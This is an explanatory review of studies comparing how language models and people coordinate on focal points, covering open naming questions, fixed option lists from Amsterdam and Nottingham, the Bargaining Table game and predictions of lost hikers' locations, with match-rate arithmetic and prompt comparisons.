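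For food, the total variation distance between the models' answers and people's is about 0.41, mainly because the models answered pizza much more often. The models would still have matched people more often than people matched one another. For car manufacturers, the distance is about 0.75, and the difference would have made matches with people less likely, because the models nearly always named a company that fewer than a quarter of people named.

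The models fell short as partners for people mostly because their most common answers differed from people's, not because their answers were inconsistent. If they had always given the answer most common among models, their match rate with people would have risen only from 30% to 31%. Always giving the most common human answer would have raised it to 49%.

### How trying to match changed the answers

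People and models changed their answers in different ways when trying to match. On nine of the 12 topics, people's most common answer was the same whether they were just picking or trying to match. Trying to match mostly led them to give that answer more often. For instance, the share of people choosing "a" as their letter rose from 42% to 73%, and the share naming "cancer" as their disease rose from 33% to 51%.

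The models' most common answer changed on six topics when they had to match instead of just pick. Some changes brought them closer to people. For character traits, they moved from empathy to honesty, which was also people's most common answer. Few of their answers were New York when they were just naming a city, but 27% were when they had to match. Other changes brought them no closer. When just picking, both models and people most often chose the letter "a" and the triangle. When they had to match, the models moved to "e" and the circle, while people stayed with "a" and moved to the square.

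On balance, the changes helped the models match people who were also trying to match. The models succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 20% if they had kept their picking answers. The match rate rose even for letters, because "a" became more common among the models' answers along with "e". These gains came even though the prompt told the models that their partner was another model. The answers models give when trying to match are therefore often fairly obvious to people too, though not always the most obvious.

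On the number question, Mehta and colleagues' students favoured 7 when any answer was allowed but switched to 1 when they needed to match. The models did the same, while the Americans in 2025 favoured 2 in both cases. The models may have chosen 1 because it is the first positive number, or because they had learned from the many texts on focal points that people choose it. If they were relying on the published results, they did so inconsistently, because most of Mehta and colleagues' students chose red when trying to match and the models chose blue.

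The score also depends a lot on which people the models are compared with. On colours, the same model answers would match the Americans 54% of the time but Mehta and colleagues' students only about 33%. On numbers, they would match the Americans about 18% of the time and the students about a third of the time.

### Missing information about the partner

In several of the mismatches, the American participants tended to coordinate on American answers, such as Ford and New York, while the models gave more international ones, such as Toyota and Paris. The athletes the participants named most often were the basketball players Michael Jordan and LeBron James, followed by Tom Brady, an American football player. Nearly half of the models' athletes were the footballers Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo. The participants could guess that their partners also lived in the United States, but the prompt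 included nothing to indicate that the models' partners would be American.

For the month question, people probably relied on a different piece of shared knowledge, the date of the survey. This explanation for their choice of November is an inference, because Ballestero and colleagues did not ask participants for their reasons. The models also gave their answers in November, but their prompts did not include the date.

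An older result makes the explanation more plausible. Mehta and colleagues asked students to write down any year, and slides by Geurts (2015) reproduce the answers. Only 7% wrote 1990 when they were simply picking a year, but 61% did when they were trying to match each other's answers. The experiment presumably took place in 1990, and few other years could have seemed special to all the students.

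A developer might easily correct both kinds of mismatch by adding the date and the partner's country to the prompt, since the model may already know what people in that country would say. Other mismatches look harder to fix this way. Perhaps the only fact about the partner that could change a model's answer from "e" to "a", or from influenza to cancer, is that the partner is a person.

### Telling the models that their partner is a person

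Ballestero and colleagues tried something close to this by repeating the experiment with prompts that said "another person" would be choosing, instead of another language model. The change affected the models' reasoning, which now usually referred to a human partner if it mentioned the partner's identity at all, but the agreement rate hardly changed. In the coordination condition it rose by 0.9 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 1.1, so the true effect could easily be zero. Telling a model that its partner was using an identical copy of it raised agreement by 1.7 points, which was not a clear effect either.

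These results do not show that the models ignored the information, because the agreement rate compares a model only with its own copies and would miss a change that all the copies make together. For example, if a model always said "e" when its partner was a model and always said "a" when its partner was a person, its agreement rate would be 100% in both conditions, while its match rate with people would rise from 6% to 73%. Ballestero and colleagues report the agreement rates for this variation but not the answers themselves, so we cannot tell how much the models changed their answers in this way.

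The same gap affects the estimates in the table above. The models gave those answers when the expected partner was another model, and many were good choices for that partner. Toyota, for example, would have matched another model nearly every time. A model that answers Toyota with another model might answer Ford with an American, and the estimated match rate of 23% would then be too low. The estimates are better evidence of what models pick by default than of the highest match rate they could reach with people.

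Ballestero and colleagues also asked 14 of the models to answer as particular people. They drew 50 participants from the human study and wrote a short profile of each, with age, gender, ethnicity, occupation and education. A model might answer as a 31-year-old white male teacher with a university education. They also told the models that their partner was another person.

With these personas, the models' agreement rates moved somewhat closer to people's, but models were still better than people at matching and clearly worse at differing. When the partners were two different models, personas made them worse at matching and no better at differing. The profiles did not say which country the person lived in, which might have mattered.

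Pooling the 16 models also hides any differences between them. Each model contributed about the same number of answers, so the estimated match rate of 30% is close to the average of their individual rates, but some models may have done much better and others much worse. For example, on letters, a model that always answered "a" would match 73% of people, while one that always answered "e" would match 6%. A developer choosing a model to work with people would want to know that model's own match rate.

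### Newer models and plain naming

The models in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment are now at least a year old. Parikh has since asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and also to pick any word. None of the prompts mentioned a partner, so the study resembles the picking condition. Each model answered most prompts eight times.

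Newer models are at least as uniform. For 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of the models' responses. Some of these answers also came up in the matching experiment, such as rose (92% of the flowers named) and Toyota (94% of the car brands). Even when the models could pick any English word, 46% of their answers were "serendipity". Later versions of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen gave more conventional answers than earlier ones, but several recent Claude models gave less conventional answers than their predecessors.

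When a model did not give the most common answer, it usually gave the same second choice as other models. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup. Two models can therefore match fairly often even when neither gives the most common answer, which helps explain why agreement between different models stays so high.

Parikh compared some of these answers with those from a study published in 2004, in which American undergraduates listed as many members of each category as they could. Only the first item on each student's list counted. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, but only 36% of the students'. When each model was given one vote, the models and students had the same favourite in five of the 14 categories with complete human data.

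That proportion is close to the one in Ballestero and colleagues' picking condition, where people and models also shared a favourite on five of the 12 topics. This may be partly a coincidence, because the two studies used different people, different models and mostly different questions, and the students wrote lists while the models gave one word each. But the similarity gives no reason to think that newer models would have been much closer to people.

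In Parikh's comparison, 92% of the models' votes went to something that at least one student had put first. But the models rarely gave the students' second and third most popular answers. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of students but came up only three times in 828 model answers. Missing these answers does little harm when everyone is trying to match, but it matters more when a person has not realised that there is anything to coordinate on and simply says what comes to mind.

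The students' and models' answers differed most on countries. Two thirds of the students named their own country, the United States. The models named it in two of 820 answers, and most of their other answers were Japan, France or Canada. The split resembles the one between Ford and Toyota but is more extreme. A model has no home country to name, and its answer may not take into account that the person it is talking to has one.

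Small changes in wording can also create a clear favourite. When Parikh asked the models for a gemstone, they split their answers among diamond, sapphire, ruby and emerald, and diamond came first with only 30%. When 44 of the models had to name "a precious stone", the phrase used with the students, 88% of their answers were diamond. A model and a person may therefore fail to match if the task is worded slightly differently for each, even if they would have given the same answer to the same question.

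## Do models choose as people do from a fixed list?

A fixed list gives both players the same options in the same words, so a model can't miss a person's answer by thinking of something else, but it can still choose a different option. In experiments by Aharon and colleagues, models from the same family agreed with one another about as often as people did, or more often, but on several questions they favoured an option that few people chose. GPT-oss-120B's results suggest that with an ordinary prompt it would have matched people in Nottingham no more often than a player choosing at random.

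### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Aharon and colleagues took their questions from Bardsley and colleagues' two experiments, 14 from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham, and used the answers of around 50 people for comparison. Each question lists a few options with a number of points beside each. One of them offers five times of the week, all worth 10 points. The players answered under three instructions:

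- **Pick:** the player earns the points shown on the option she chooses.
- **Guess:** the player earns the points if she correctly guesses what her partner chooses.
- **Coordinate:** both players earn the points if they choose the same option.

When the task was to guess or coordinate, the prompt described the model's partner as "another LLM". Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 times for each of three random orders of the options. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their main analysis covers seven open-weight models: three versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, two versions of Qwen 2 with 72 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. The newest of the seven came out in August 2025.

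The table gives the average NCI, where random choice scores 1. The Llama column combines the answers of the three Llama models, and the Qwen column combines those of the two Qwen models.

| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
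| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People in Amsterdam agreed only slightly more when guessing what others would choose than when picking, but much more when coordinating. Guessing can't explain most of that increase, so the participants were probably looking for a rule, as team reasoning predicts. In Nottingham, people agreed nearly as much when guessing as when coordinating, which fits cognitive hierarchy theory. The Nottingham questions are therefore probably the better test of whether a model knows what appeals to people. A model might do well on the Amsterdam questions just by finding the odd one out.

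The models' scores depended much less than people's on whether the instruction was to pick or to coordinate. In Nottingham, Llama scored 2.21 when picking and only 2.50 when coordinating. Ballestero and colleagues found the same pattern with open questions, where models often agreed even when the instructions gave them no reason to.

### Agreement within and between families

In Nottingham, the Llama models scored higher than people when coordinating, and the Qwen models scored only slightly lower. But when Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers of all seven models, people clearly did better.

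The difference arises because a family's score counts only pairs of answers from that family. In a pool with equal numbers of answers from two families, half of the pairs are mixed:

pooled NCI = ¼ × first family's NCI + ¼ × second family's NCI + ½ × mixed NCI,

where the mixed NCI is the rate at which the two families match, multiplied by the number of options. With Llama at 2.50 and Qwen at 2.14, the mixed NCI would have to be about 2.04 for the pool to equal the human score of 2.18. If the two families matched each other only by chance, the pool would score 1.66, even though each family agreed well within itself. The actual pool also includes the GPT-oss models, which adds more mixed pairs.

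Aharon and colleagues write that people still outperform models of a single family in Nottingham when guessing and coordinating. Their figures do not support this for Llama, which scored higher than people on both tasks, or for Qwen when guessing.

### Choosing by position

Some of the agreement between models comes from the order of the list. Models often chose the first option and explained that another model would probably do the same. Choosing the first option is reasonable if both players see the same list in the same order, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the order might differ. Aharon and colleagues report that people rarely use this rule on these questions.

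Shuffling the options only partly corrects for this habit, because each question appeared in just three orders. Suppose a model always picks the first of five options. If the three orders begin with different options, each of those three options gets a third of the model's 90 answers, so the agreement rate is about 33% and the NCI is 1.6. If two of the orders begin with the same option, the NCI is about 2.8.

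This model would score about 2.3 on average over all possible draws of three list orders, assuming that the index combines the answers from all three. That is higher than the human score in Nottingham, even though the model ignores the content of the options. If it played with a partner whose list was shuffled separately, they would match only 20% of the time, which is an NCI of 1. Scores of around 2 are therefore weak evidence that models share a sense of which options stand out.

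### Four questions from Nottingham

The choices on individual questions are more informative. Aharon and colleagues discuss four of the Nottingham questions in detail. Three of these had the largest gaps between people and models, so the models probably resembled people more on the other questions. The table gives the usual answers when players had to anticipate a partner's choice.

| Options | People | Models |
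|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | two answers, about which they were divided |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | whichever came first |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | often 1979 |
| win champagne, win chocolate, win money, win nothing, win a trophy | win money | often win chocolate |

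Saturday night appeals to people because it is a time for rest and seeing friends. The models evidently had this information but did not use it consistently with the ordinary prompt. When a prompt asked them to choose what a person from Nottingham would like, they chose Saturday night almost every time, and their NCI for coordinating reached 4.74 out of 5.

When people tried to coordinate on the list of places, their NCI was 2.88, so two people would agree about 58% of the time. Florida was the clear favourite, so roughly 70% to 76% of people must have chosen it. A model that takes the first option in a shuffled list would choose Florida about one time in five.

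Asking for what a person from Nottingham would like did not help here. Aharon and colleagues then tried a prompt that recommended an option entirely different from the others, and the models switched to Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. Their NCI for coordinating was then 2.86, almost exactly the human score, so they matched one another about as often as people did. But the models mostly chose a different answer from people. At least 70% of people chose Florida, so a model that chose Ontario would match at most 30% of them.

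The gap is larger for the prizes. People's NCI of 4.33 implies that about 93% of them chose money, so a model that chooses chocolate would match at most 7% of them, compared with 20% for a model choosing at random. Trying to match did not help the models agree even with one another, as their NCI was slightly lower when coordinating (2.71) than when picking (2.80).

Recommending that the models choose the odd one out raised their NCI on this question to 3.25, which Aharon and colleagues describe as a substantial improvement that approaches human performance. But the models now most often chose "win nothing", the only option without a prize, and no more than 7% of people can have chosen that either.

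From the list of years, people who were guessing mostly chose 2000, the start of a new millennium. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. This is the same mistake as marking the wavy block in Bacharach's example, since few people would know that 1979 is prime.

People who were only picking a year favoured 1981. Aharon and colleagues suggest that events in Nottingham made 1980 and 1981 attractive. Participants may also have picked their birth years, since someone born in 1981 would have been in their twenties for most of the decade before Bardsley and colleagues published their results. A model could hardly predict this preference without information about who took part and when.

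### Four ways to stand out

To compare the reasons behind such choices, Aharon and colleagues used four rules that Kraus and colleagues proposed in 2000 for finding focal points:

- **Uniqueness:** the option is the only one with some property, as 1979 is the only prime.
- **Uniqueness complement:** the option is the only one *without* some property, as "win nothing" is the only option without a prize.
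- **Centrality:** the option is the midpoint of something symmetrical, as 1980 is the third of the five years.
- **Extremeness:** the option has the most or the least of something, as 2000 is the latest year and 1978 the earliest.

The rules alone do not determine what a player should choose. They support every option except 1981 when applied in this way to the list of years, so two players who know all four rules could still fail to match. Each also needs to know which rule the other will use and which properties the other will notice.

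Aharon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 assign every option to one or more of these categories, then compared people's choices with those of GPT-oss-120B. In Amsterdam, people tended to choose extreme options when picking and guessing, but moved towards the uniqueness complement, the option that lacks a property all the others have, when coordinating. Only one option can lack such a property, which fits the large rise in people's agreement. GPT-oss-120B spread its choices fairly evenly over the categories, though it chose options in the uniqueness category less often.

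In Nottingham, people used every rule except the uniqueness complement, while the model strongly favoured central options. Aharon and colleagues think this helps explain the models' weaker performance there. It explains why models would fail to match people better than it explains why they disagreed with one another, because a shared preference for the centre should help them coordinate whenever the centre is clear.

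The categories are also loose, so the comparison is only suggestive. Aharon and colleagues describe 2000 as both central and unique, although it is the highest number on its list. Ontario is the only option in Canada and the only one not in the United States, so it satisfies both uniqueness and its complement.

### More reasoning did not help

Aharon and colleagues tested whether models coordinate better when they reason for longer, by running the same GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning settings. They found no clear evidence that more reasoning raised the NCI, and the higher settings sometimes lowered it. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an increasingly elaborate analysis of the options and then chose by position anyway, for example by taking the first option in the shuffled list.

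Sometimes the extra reasoning led to a more obscure answer. When GPT-oss-120B on the high setting was told that it and its partner were from Nottingham, it often chose 1978 because the city's football club, Nottingham Forest, won the English league that year. On another question, it chose red from a list of five colours because the club plays in red.

Aharon and colleagues regard these answers as overthinking. The model had some reason to look for a local connection, because the prompt stressed the city. But football doesn't suggest a single year, since Forest also won the European Cup in 1979 and 1980. A player who chose the year of the league title would have to expect her partner to think of the club and then prefer that title to either European one, whereas 2000 stands out without any knowledge of football. The argument for red is less clearly a mistake, since most of Mehta and colleagues'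 students also chose red when trying to match on a colour.

These examples suggest why reasoning can make coordination harder. A player who thinks longer finds more ways an option could be special, and two players may settle on different ones.

The effect of writing out reasoning may depend on the model and the task. tbaylabs' *Research update* reports that it made smaller Llama models worse at coordinating and began to help at about 70 billion parameters. Those models were coordinating with copies of themselves, so the result doesn't show that reasoning would help a model match people's choices.

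### What different prompts changed

Aharon and colleagues also tried adding three kinds of advice to the prompt:

- The **culture** prompt placed the model in Amsterdam or Nottingham and asked it to choose what a person from there would like to do or have. For guessing and coordinating, it also described the partner as a human from the same city.
- The **saliency** prompt recommended an option entirely different from the others, such as one from another category.
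- The **all-features** prompt defined Kraus and colleagues' four rules and told the model to look for an option that was the only one on the list to satisfy one of them. If several options qualified, it was to prefer a unique one, then an extreme one, then a central one and finally a uniqueness complement.

The table gives the resulting NCI for each family.

| | Llama: culture | Llama: saliency | Llama: all-features | Qwen: culture | Qwen: saliency | Qwen: all-features |
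|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 2.34 | 2.83 | 2.23 | 2.98 | 2.30 | 1.90 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 2.58 | 2.56 | 2.06 | 3.00 | 2.08 | 1.98 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 2.59 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.80 | 2.17 | 2.08 |
| Nottingham, pick | 2.48 | 2.24 | 1.87 | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.74 |
| Nottingham, guess | 2.47 | 1.94 | 2.07 | 2.58 | 2.00 | 1.78 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.66 | 2.29 | 2.05 | 2.31 | 1.69 | 1.77 |

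The culture prompt raised both families' scores in both cities under all three instructions. The other two prompts were less useful, and for the coordination task in Nottingham, both reduced agreement within each family compared with giving no advice.

For coordination, the "culture" prompt made several changes at once. It replaced a language-model partner with a human one, specified a city that both players shared, and turned the task into a question about what people enjoy. Any of these could have helped. For Saturday night, asking about enjoyment may have been enough, since the answer would be much the same in most cities. Testing one change at a time could separate their effects. It would be particularly useful to know how much the models improve when the only change is telling them that their partner is a person.

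Higher agreement also doesn't necessarily mean that a prompt helped the models reason about a partner. The culture prompt raised Qwen's NCI for picking in Amsterdam from 1.77 to 2.98, even though picking involves no partner. The prompt seems to have narrowed the range of answers the models drew from, which helps them match people only if people choose the remaining answers.

### Pooling people with a model

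Aharon and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They sampled 50 answers from people, 50 from GPT-oss-120B and 50 from the two combined, then compared the NCI of the combined sample with that of people alone. The table shows how much adding the model's answers changed the score.

| | Ordinary prompt | Culture | Saliency | All-features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.52 | +0.16 |
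| Amsterdam, guess | −0.17 | +0.31 | +0.34 | +0.16 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | −0.54 | −0.09 | +0.01 | −0.06 |
| Nottingham, pick | −0.19 | +0.15 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| Nottingham, guess | −0.68 | −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.65 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | −0.87 | −0.49 | −1.04 | −0.66 |

With the ordinary prompt, adding the model lowered the NCI for coordinating by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The culture prompt reduced the drop in Nottingham to 0.49, but no prompt removed it.

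These figures cover every pair in the combined sample, including pairs of people and pairs of model answers, so they are not match rates between people and the model. If people and the model each supply half of the answers, the formula for two model families applies here too, with a quarter of the weight on pairs of people, a quarter on pairs of model answers and half on mixed pairs. The pooled score can therefore rise just because the model gives the same answer more often.

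For example, suppose people spread their answers evenly over five options, while a model always chooses the same one. The people have an NCI of 1 and the model has an NCI of 5. A person and the model match 20% of the time, as often as by chance, so the mixed NCI is 1. The pooled NCI is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 2. Adding the model doubles the score, even though the model matches people no more often than chance would. The gains for picking in the table may have a similar cause, since people's picks varied widely.

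The same formula limits how well the model could have matched people. For coordinating in Nottingham with the ordinary prompt, the pooled NCI was 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31. Pairs of people contribute ¼ × 2.18, or about 0.55, to this figure. Pairs of model answers contribute at least about 0.25, because the model's own NCI can't be much below 1. This leaves at most about 0.51 for mixed pairs, which make up half of all pairs, so the mixed NCI is at most about 1.03, barely above chance. The more consistently the model answered, the lower the mixed NCI must have been.

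This estimate assumes that people and the model contributed equally to the combined sample, and samples of 50 answers leave room for error. The ordinary prompt told GPT-oss-120B that its partner was another language model, so it was not asked to match people. Even so, the result is much worse than for open questions, where a model would have matched a person nearly as often as another person would.

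The difference between the tasks may explain part of this. When players can name any city, knowing which cities are famous rules out nearly all possible answers, and models easily learn which ones are famous from text. A list of five options already narrows the choice for both players, so a model gains an advantage only if it predicts which of a few familiar things people will prefer or notice, which GPT-oss-120B apparently did not do on these lists.

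The culture prompt probably improved the match rate in Nottingham. It raised the pooled NCI by 0.38. For the model's agreement with itself to explain that whole increase, its own NCI would have had to rise by about 1.5, but the same prompt raised Llama's and Qwen's scores for coordinating there by less than 0.2. If GPT-oss-120B was about as consistent as those two families, its match rate on a five-option question would have risen from roughly 7% to 21%, compared with about 44% for two people.

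The saliency prompt had opposite effects in the two cities. In the Amsterdam coordination task, it eliminated the loss from adding the model, while in Nottingham it increased the loss from 0.87 to 1.04. This would be expected if people in Amsterdam were looking for the odd one out and people in Nottingham were choosing what they thought others would like. Advising the model to choose the odd one out works when people are doing the same, but it leads the model to choose Ontario and "win nothing" when people are choosing Florida and money.

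## Do shared focal points survive conflicting interests and real terrain?

Two people dividing something valuable would each like the larger share, unlike players trying to name the same flower, who don't care which flower it is. But both still lose if they claim the same things. Aharon and colleagues tested GPT-oss-120B on such a game, using choices that people had made earlier. Based on the payoffs they report, the model and a person agreed on how to divide an estimated 70% of the value at stake, compared with 64% for two people. A fixed rule that gives everything to whichever player is nearer to it did better than either pairing.

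### The Bargaining Table

Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer (2020), in *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance in Divergent Interest Tacit Coordination Games*, had students play the Bargaining Table. The board is a 9 by 9 grid with one square for a blue player, one for an orange player, and discs of different values scattered around them. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on who gets a disc, that player earns its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

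On the first board that Aharon and colleagues gave the model, the blue player is at row 6, column 2 and the orange player is at row 6, column 9. The table lists the five discs and their straight-line distances from each player.

| Disc (row, column) | Value | Distance from blue | Distance from orange | Nearer player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1) | 3 | 2.2 | 8.2 | blue |
| (4, 4) | 3 | 2.8 | 5.4 | blue |
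| (1, 7) | 3 | 7.1 | 5.4 | orange |
| (1, 8) | 1 | 7.8 | 5.1 | orange |
| (9, 8) | 2 | 6.7 | 3.2 | orange |

If both players assign each disc to the nearer player, they earn 6 points each. A disc is worth the same wherever it lies, so players can't pick out this division from the payoffs alone. They can't pick it out by fairness either, because there are six ways to split these discs equally. Two players who each chose one of the six at random would agree on half of the value on average, the same as if they tossed a coin for every disc.

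Because the penalty is small, players have an incentive to claim more discs. Suppose a disc lies nearer to orange, and orange would give it up with probability *q*. Claiming a disc of value *v* earns blue *qv* − 0.2(1 − *q*)*v* on average. Leaving it to orange loses blue 0.2*qv* on average, because blue incurs the penalty if orange has assigned the disc to blue. Claiming is therefore better whenever *q* exceeds one in seven. But claiming all five discs would reduce blue's payoff from 6 to 4.8 if orange always followed the nearest-player rule.

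### GPT-oss-120B against recorded human choices

Mizrahi and colleagues had 93 students play ten fixed boards, 41 as blue and 52 as orange. Some boards favour blue and others orange, but over all ten the nearest-player rule gives each side 52 points. Aharon and colleagues described the boards to GPT-oss-120B in words, then scored its assignments against the students' recorded ones, so nobody played the model live. The students saw no results between boards, so they could not have adapted to the model in live play, but they might have claimed different discs if they had known their partner was a program.

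Mizrahi and colleagues had already tested several simple agents in the same way:

- The **cooperative** agent assigns every disc to the nearer player.
- The **greedy** agent assigns every disc to itself.
- The **adaptive** agent estimates how likely its partner is to follow the nearest-player rule. It follows the rule itself with that probability and otherwise claims everything.

The adaptive agent learned from 38 other students and used a questionnaire measure of how much each partner cared about other people's payoffs, which GPT-oss-120B did not have.

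The table shows what each kind of blue player earned with a human orange player over the ten boards. The last column is an estimate. The discs are worth 104 points in total, and each disputed point lowers the pair's total payoff by 0.4, so if the players agree on discs worth *V*, their total payoff is *V* − 0.4(104 − *V*).

| Blue player | Blue's payoff | Human partner's payoff | Total | Share of value agreed |
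|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 | 64% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 | 70% |
| Cooperative agent | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 | 74% |
| Adaptive agent | 36.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 | 64% |
| Greedy agent | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 | 47% |

Both sides did better when the model replaced the human player, whether it played blue or orange. As orange, the model earned 33.6 and its human partner 27.7, for a total of 61.3. The cooperative agent's lead was larger in the orange role, with a total of 75.7 and agreement on 81% of the value.

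The greedy and adaptive agents earned more than the model for themselves, at their partners' expense. Mizrahi and colleagues found that the adaptive agent earned the most, though in Aharon and colleagues' recalculation the greedy agent earned slightly more as blue. They expect the greedy strategy to earn less if the penalty for disagreeing is higher.

Aharon and colleagues describe the model's play as closest to the cooperative agent's, but the payoffs suggest that it agreed with people more often without asking for less than they did. The greedy agent's score shows how much people left for their partner. If human orange players assigned discs worth *A* to blue, a greedy blue player earns *A* − 0.2(104 − *A*). A score of 37.5 makes *A* about 49, so those people claimed about 55 of the 104 points for themselves. By similar arithmetic, GPT-oss-120B claimed about 53 points as blue and 59 as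 orange, while people claimed about 53 and 55. The model did better because the discs it claimed were more often the ones people were willing to give it.

This is good evidence that the model shares a focal point with people, especially because the prompt did not mention distance or suggest a rule. But an agent that followed the nearest-player rule, which takes one line of code, was a better partner than the model. Training on text may have taught the model that nearness matters without making it apply the rule consistently.

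### A larger model was a better partner

When playing blue with the ordinary prompt, the smaller GPT-oss-20B earned about 28.5 points, almost the same as GPT-oss-120B. The smaller model's human partners earned only 18.8, compared with 32.0 for the larger model's partners. By the same estimates, the smaller model claimed about 65 of the 104 points and the larger one about 52. The extra claims did not raise the smaller model's earnings because the penalties for disputed discs cancelled the gains.

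Advice about focal points could make the smaller model a worse partner. Aharon and colleagues gave models an "all-features" prompt, which told them to look for discs that were unique, central or extreme. None of these features shows which player should take a disc. With this prompt, the average payoff of GPT-oss-20B's partners fell to 9.6, while that of GPT-oss-120B's partners fell only to 30.2.

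As with the lists of options, more reasoning made little difference. With the ordinary prompt, the total payoff averaged over the two model sizes was 53.1 at low reasoning effort, 55.1 at medium and 53.6 at high.

### Why nearness may work where other cues fail

To choose Florida or Saturday night as people do, a model needs information about what those people like or expect one another to like. The nearest-player rule requires only the board, which both players can see, so a model can apply it without any information about where its partner grew up. The rule also tolerates small errors, because players who disagree about one borderline disc can still agree about the rest.

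It may depend partly on culture. Mizrahi and colleagues studied students at a single university, and they caution that cultural background affects how people play coordination games.

Other labels help people coordinate much less when their interests conflict even slightly. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs of people choose between options labelled X and Y. When both options paid each player $5, 76% chose X, so two randomly drawn players would match 64% of the time. When one option paid the first player $5.10 and the second $5, and the other option reversed those payoffs, the expected match rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from random choice. It was 46% when the larger payoff was $6 and 47% when it was $10.

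Greed doesn't explain all of these failures. When the larger payoff was $6 or $10, most players chose the option that favoured themselves. But when the difference was only ten cents, the players X favoured chose it less often than their partners did, as if each were giving way to the other.

People also chose a better-known landmark less often when the payoffs were unequal. When Crawford and colleagues asked people to imagine choosing between two Chicago skyscrapers, 90% chose the Sears Tower if the payoffs were equal, but only about 60% did if the payoffs differed by a dollar.

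This is a problem for a model that has learned human focal points from cases without conflict. A partner that always chose X would match 76% of people when the payoffs were equal, but only about half when they were not. The model would need to predict both what stands out to people and when they stop relying on it.

Nearness holds up better, though it too weakens as the stakes become more unequal. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews an earlier two-disc version of the Bargaining Table, in which both players earned nothing if they claimed the same disc. The table shows the share of the available money that players could expect to earn.

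| Values of the two discs | One disc nearer to each player | Both discs equally far from the players |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| £6 and £5 | 65% | 49% |
| £8 and £3 | 51% | 46% |
| £10 and £1 | 37% | 35% |

Nearness clearly helped coordination when the values were £6 and £5, even though that gap is larger than the ten cents that stopped the label X from working as a focal point. At £10 and £1, nearness made almost no difference.

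One reason may be that distance links a disc to a particular player, while an X printed beside an option does not link that option to either player. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this link brings ownership to mind. In the experiment, neither player got a disc that both had claimed, but there was no further penalty, so a player could never do worse by claiming every disc. Yet only 35% to 63% of the 100 participants did so, depending on the board, and people claimed discs on their own side more often than discs on the other side.

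Unequal payoffs alone seem to harm coordination less than opposed preferences do. In *The Pizza Night Game*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) studied a game in which one player earns more than the other wherever they meet, so neither has a reason to prefer one meeting place. People still used labels to coordinate successfully. A model with no stake in the outcome might therefore coordinate with people more easily than a rival bargainer would, provided they know it has no stake.

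### Predicting where lost hikers went

Aharon and colleagues also looked for focal points on real terrain, using 65 incidents in which hikers went missing in the United States. For each one, they gave a language model a map centred on the point where the search began, usually the hiker's last known position. The map showed features such as trails, roads, streams and slopes. They asked the model to name a single point where searchers would find the hiker, and measured its error as the distance from that point to where the hiker was found.

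For each incident, the model made three predictions with an ordinary prompt and three with each of four prompts that directed it towards human movement and prominent terrain features. Over all 65 incidents, the best of these four prompts reduced the average error by only 11 metres.

Aharon and colleagues then used two other models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to separate out the incidents in which the hiker turned up at or near a prominent feature, such as a trail junction or an isolated lake.

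| Model that classified the incidents | "Focal" incidents | Error with ordinary prompt | Error with best focal prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 36 | 2,580 m | 2,410 m | 170 m |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 19 | 3,086 m | 2,882 m | 203 m |

Both gains are about 7% of the original error. The evidence for the second is weaker because correcting for the four prompts tried would raise its p-value from 0.026 to about 0.10.

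The larger problem is that GPT-5.5 and Gemini were shown the hiker's true location on a map before they classified it as focal or not. A prompt that steers guesses towards prominent features will tend to help in cases selected because the answer lay near one, and should do harm in the others. The prompt improved predictions by an average of 170 metres on the 36 incidents GPT-5.5 classified as focal but by only 11 metres overall, so it must have made them about 185 metres worse on the remaining 29.

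A search team can't know in advance which kind of case it has. It couldn't have worked this out from the maps alone, because GPT-5.5 judged that all 65 had enough prominent features to guide a search, and Gemini judged that 64 did. The 11-metre gain therefore better indicates how useful the prompt would be in practice.

Aharon and colleagues also chose each map's width, between 8 and 20 kilometres, to include the place where searchers found the hiker, so a wide map hinted that the hiker had gone a long way. The hint was the same for every prompt, so it need not have biased the comparison between prompts, but it makes the errors a poor guide to how well a model would do in a real search.

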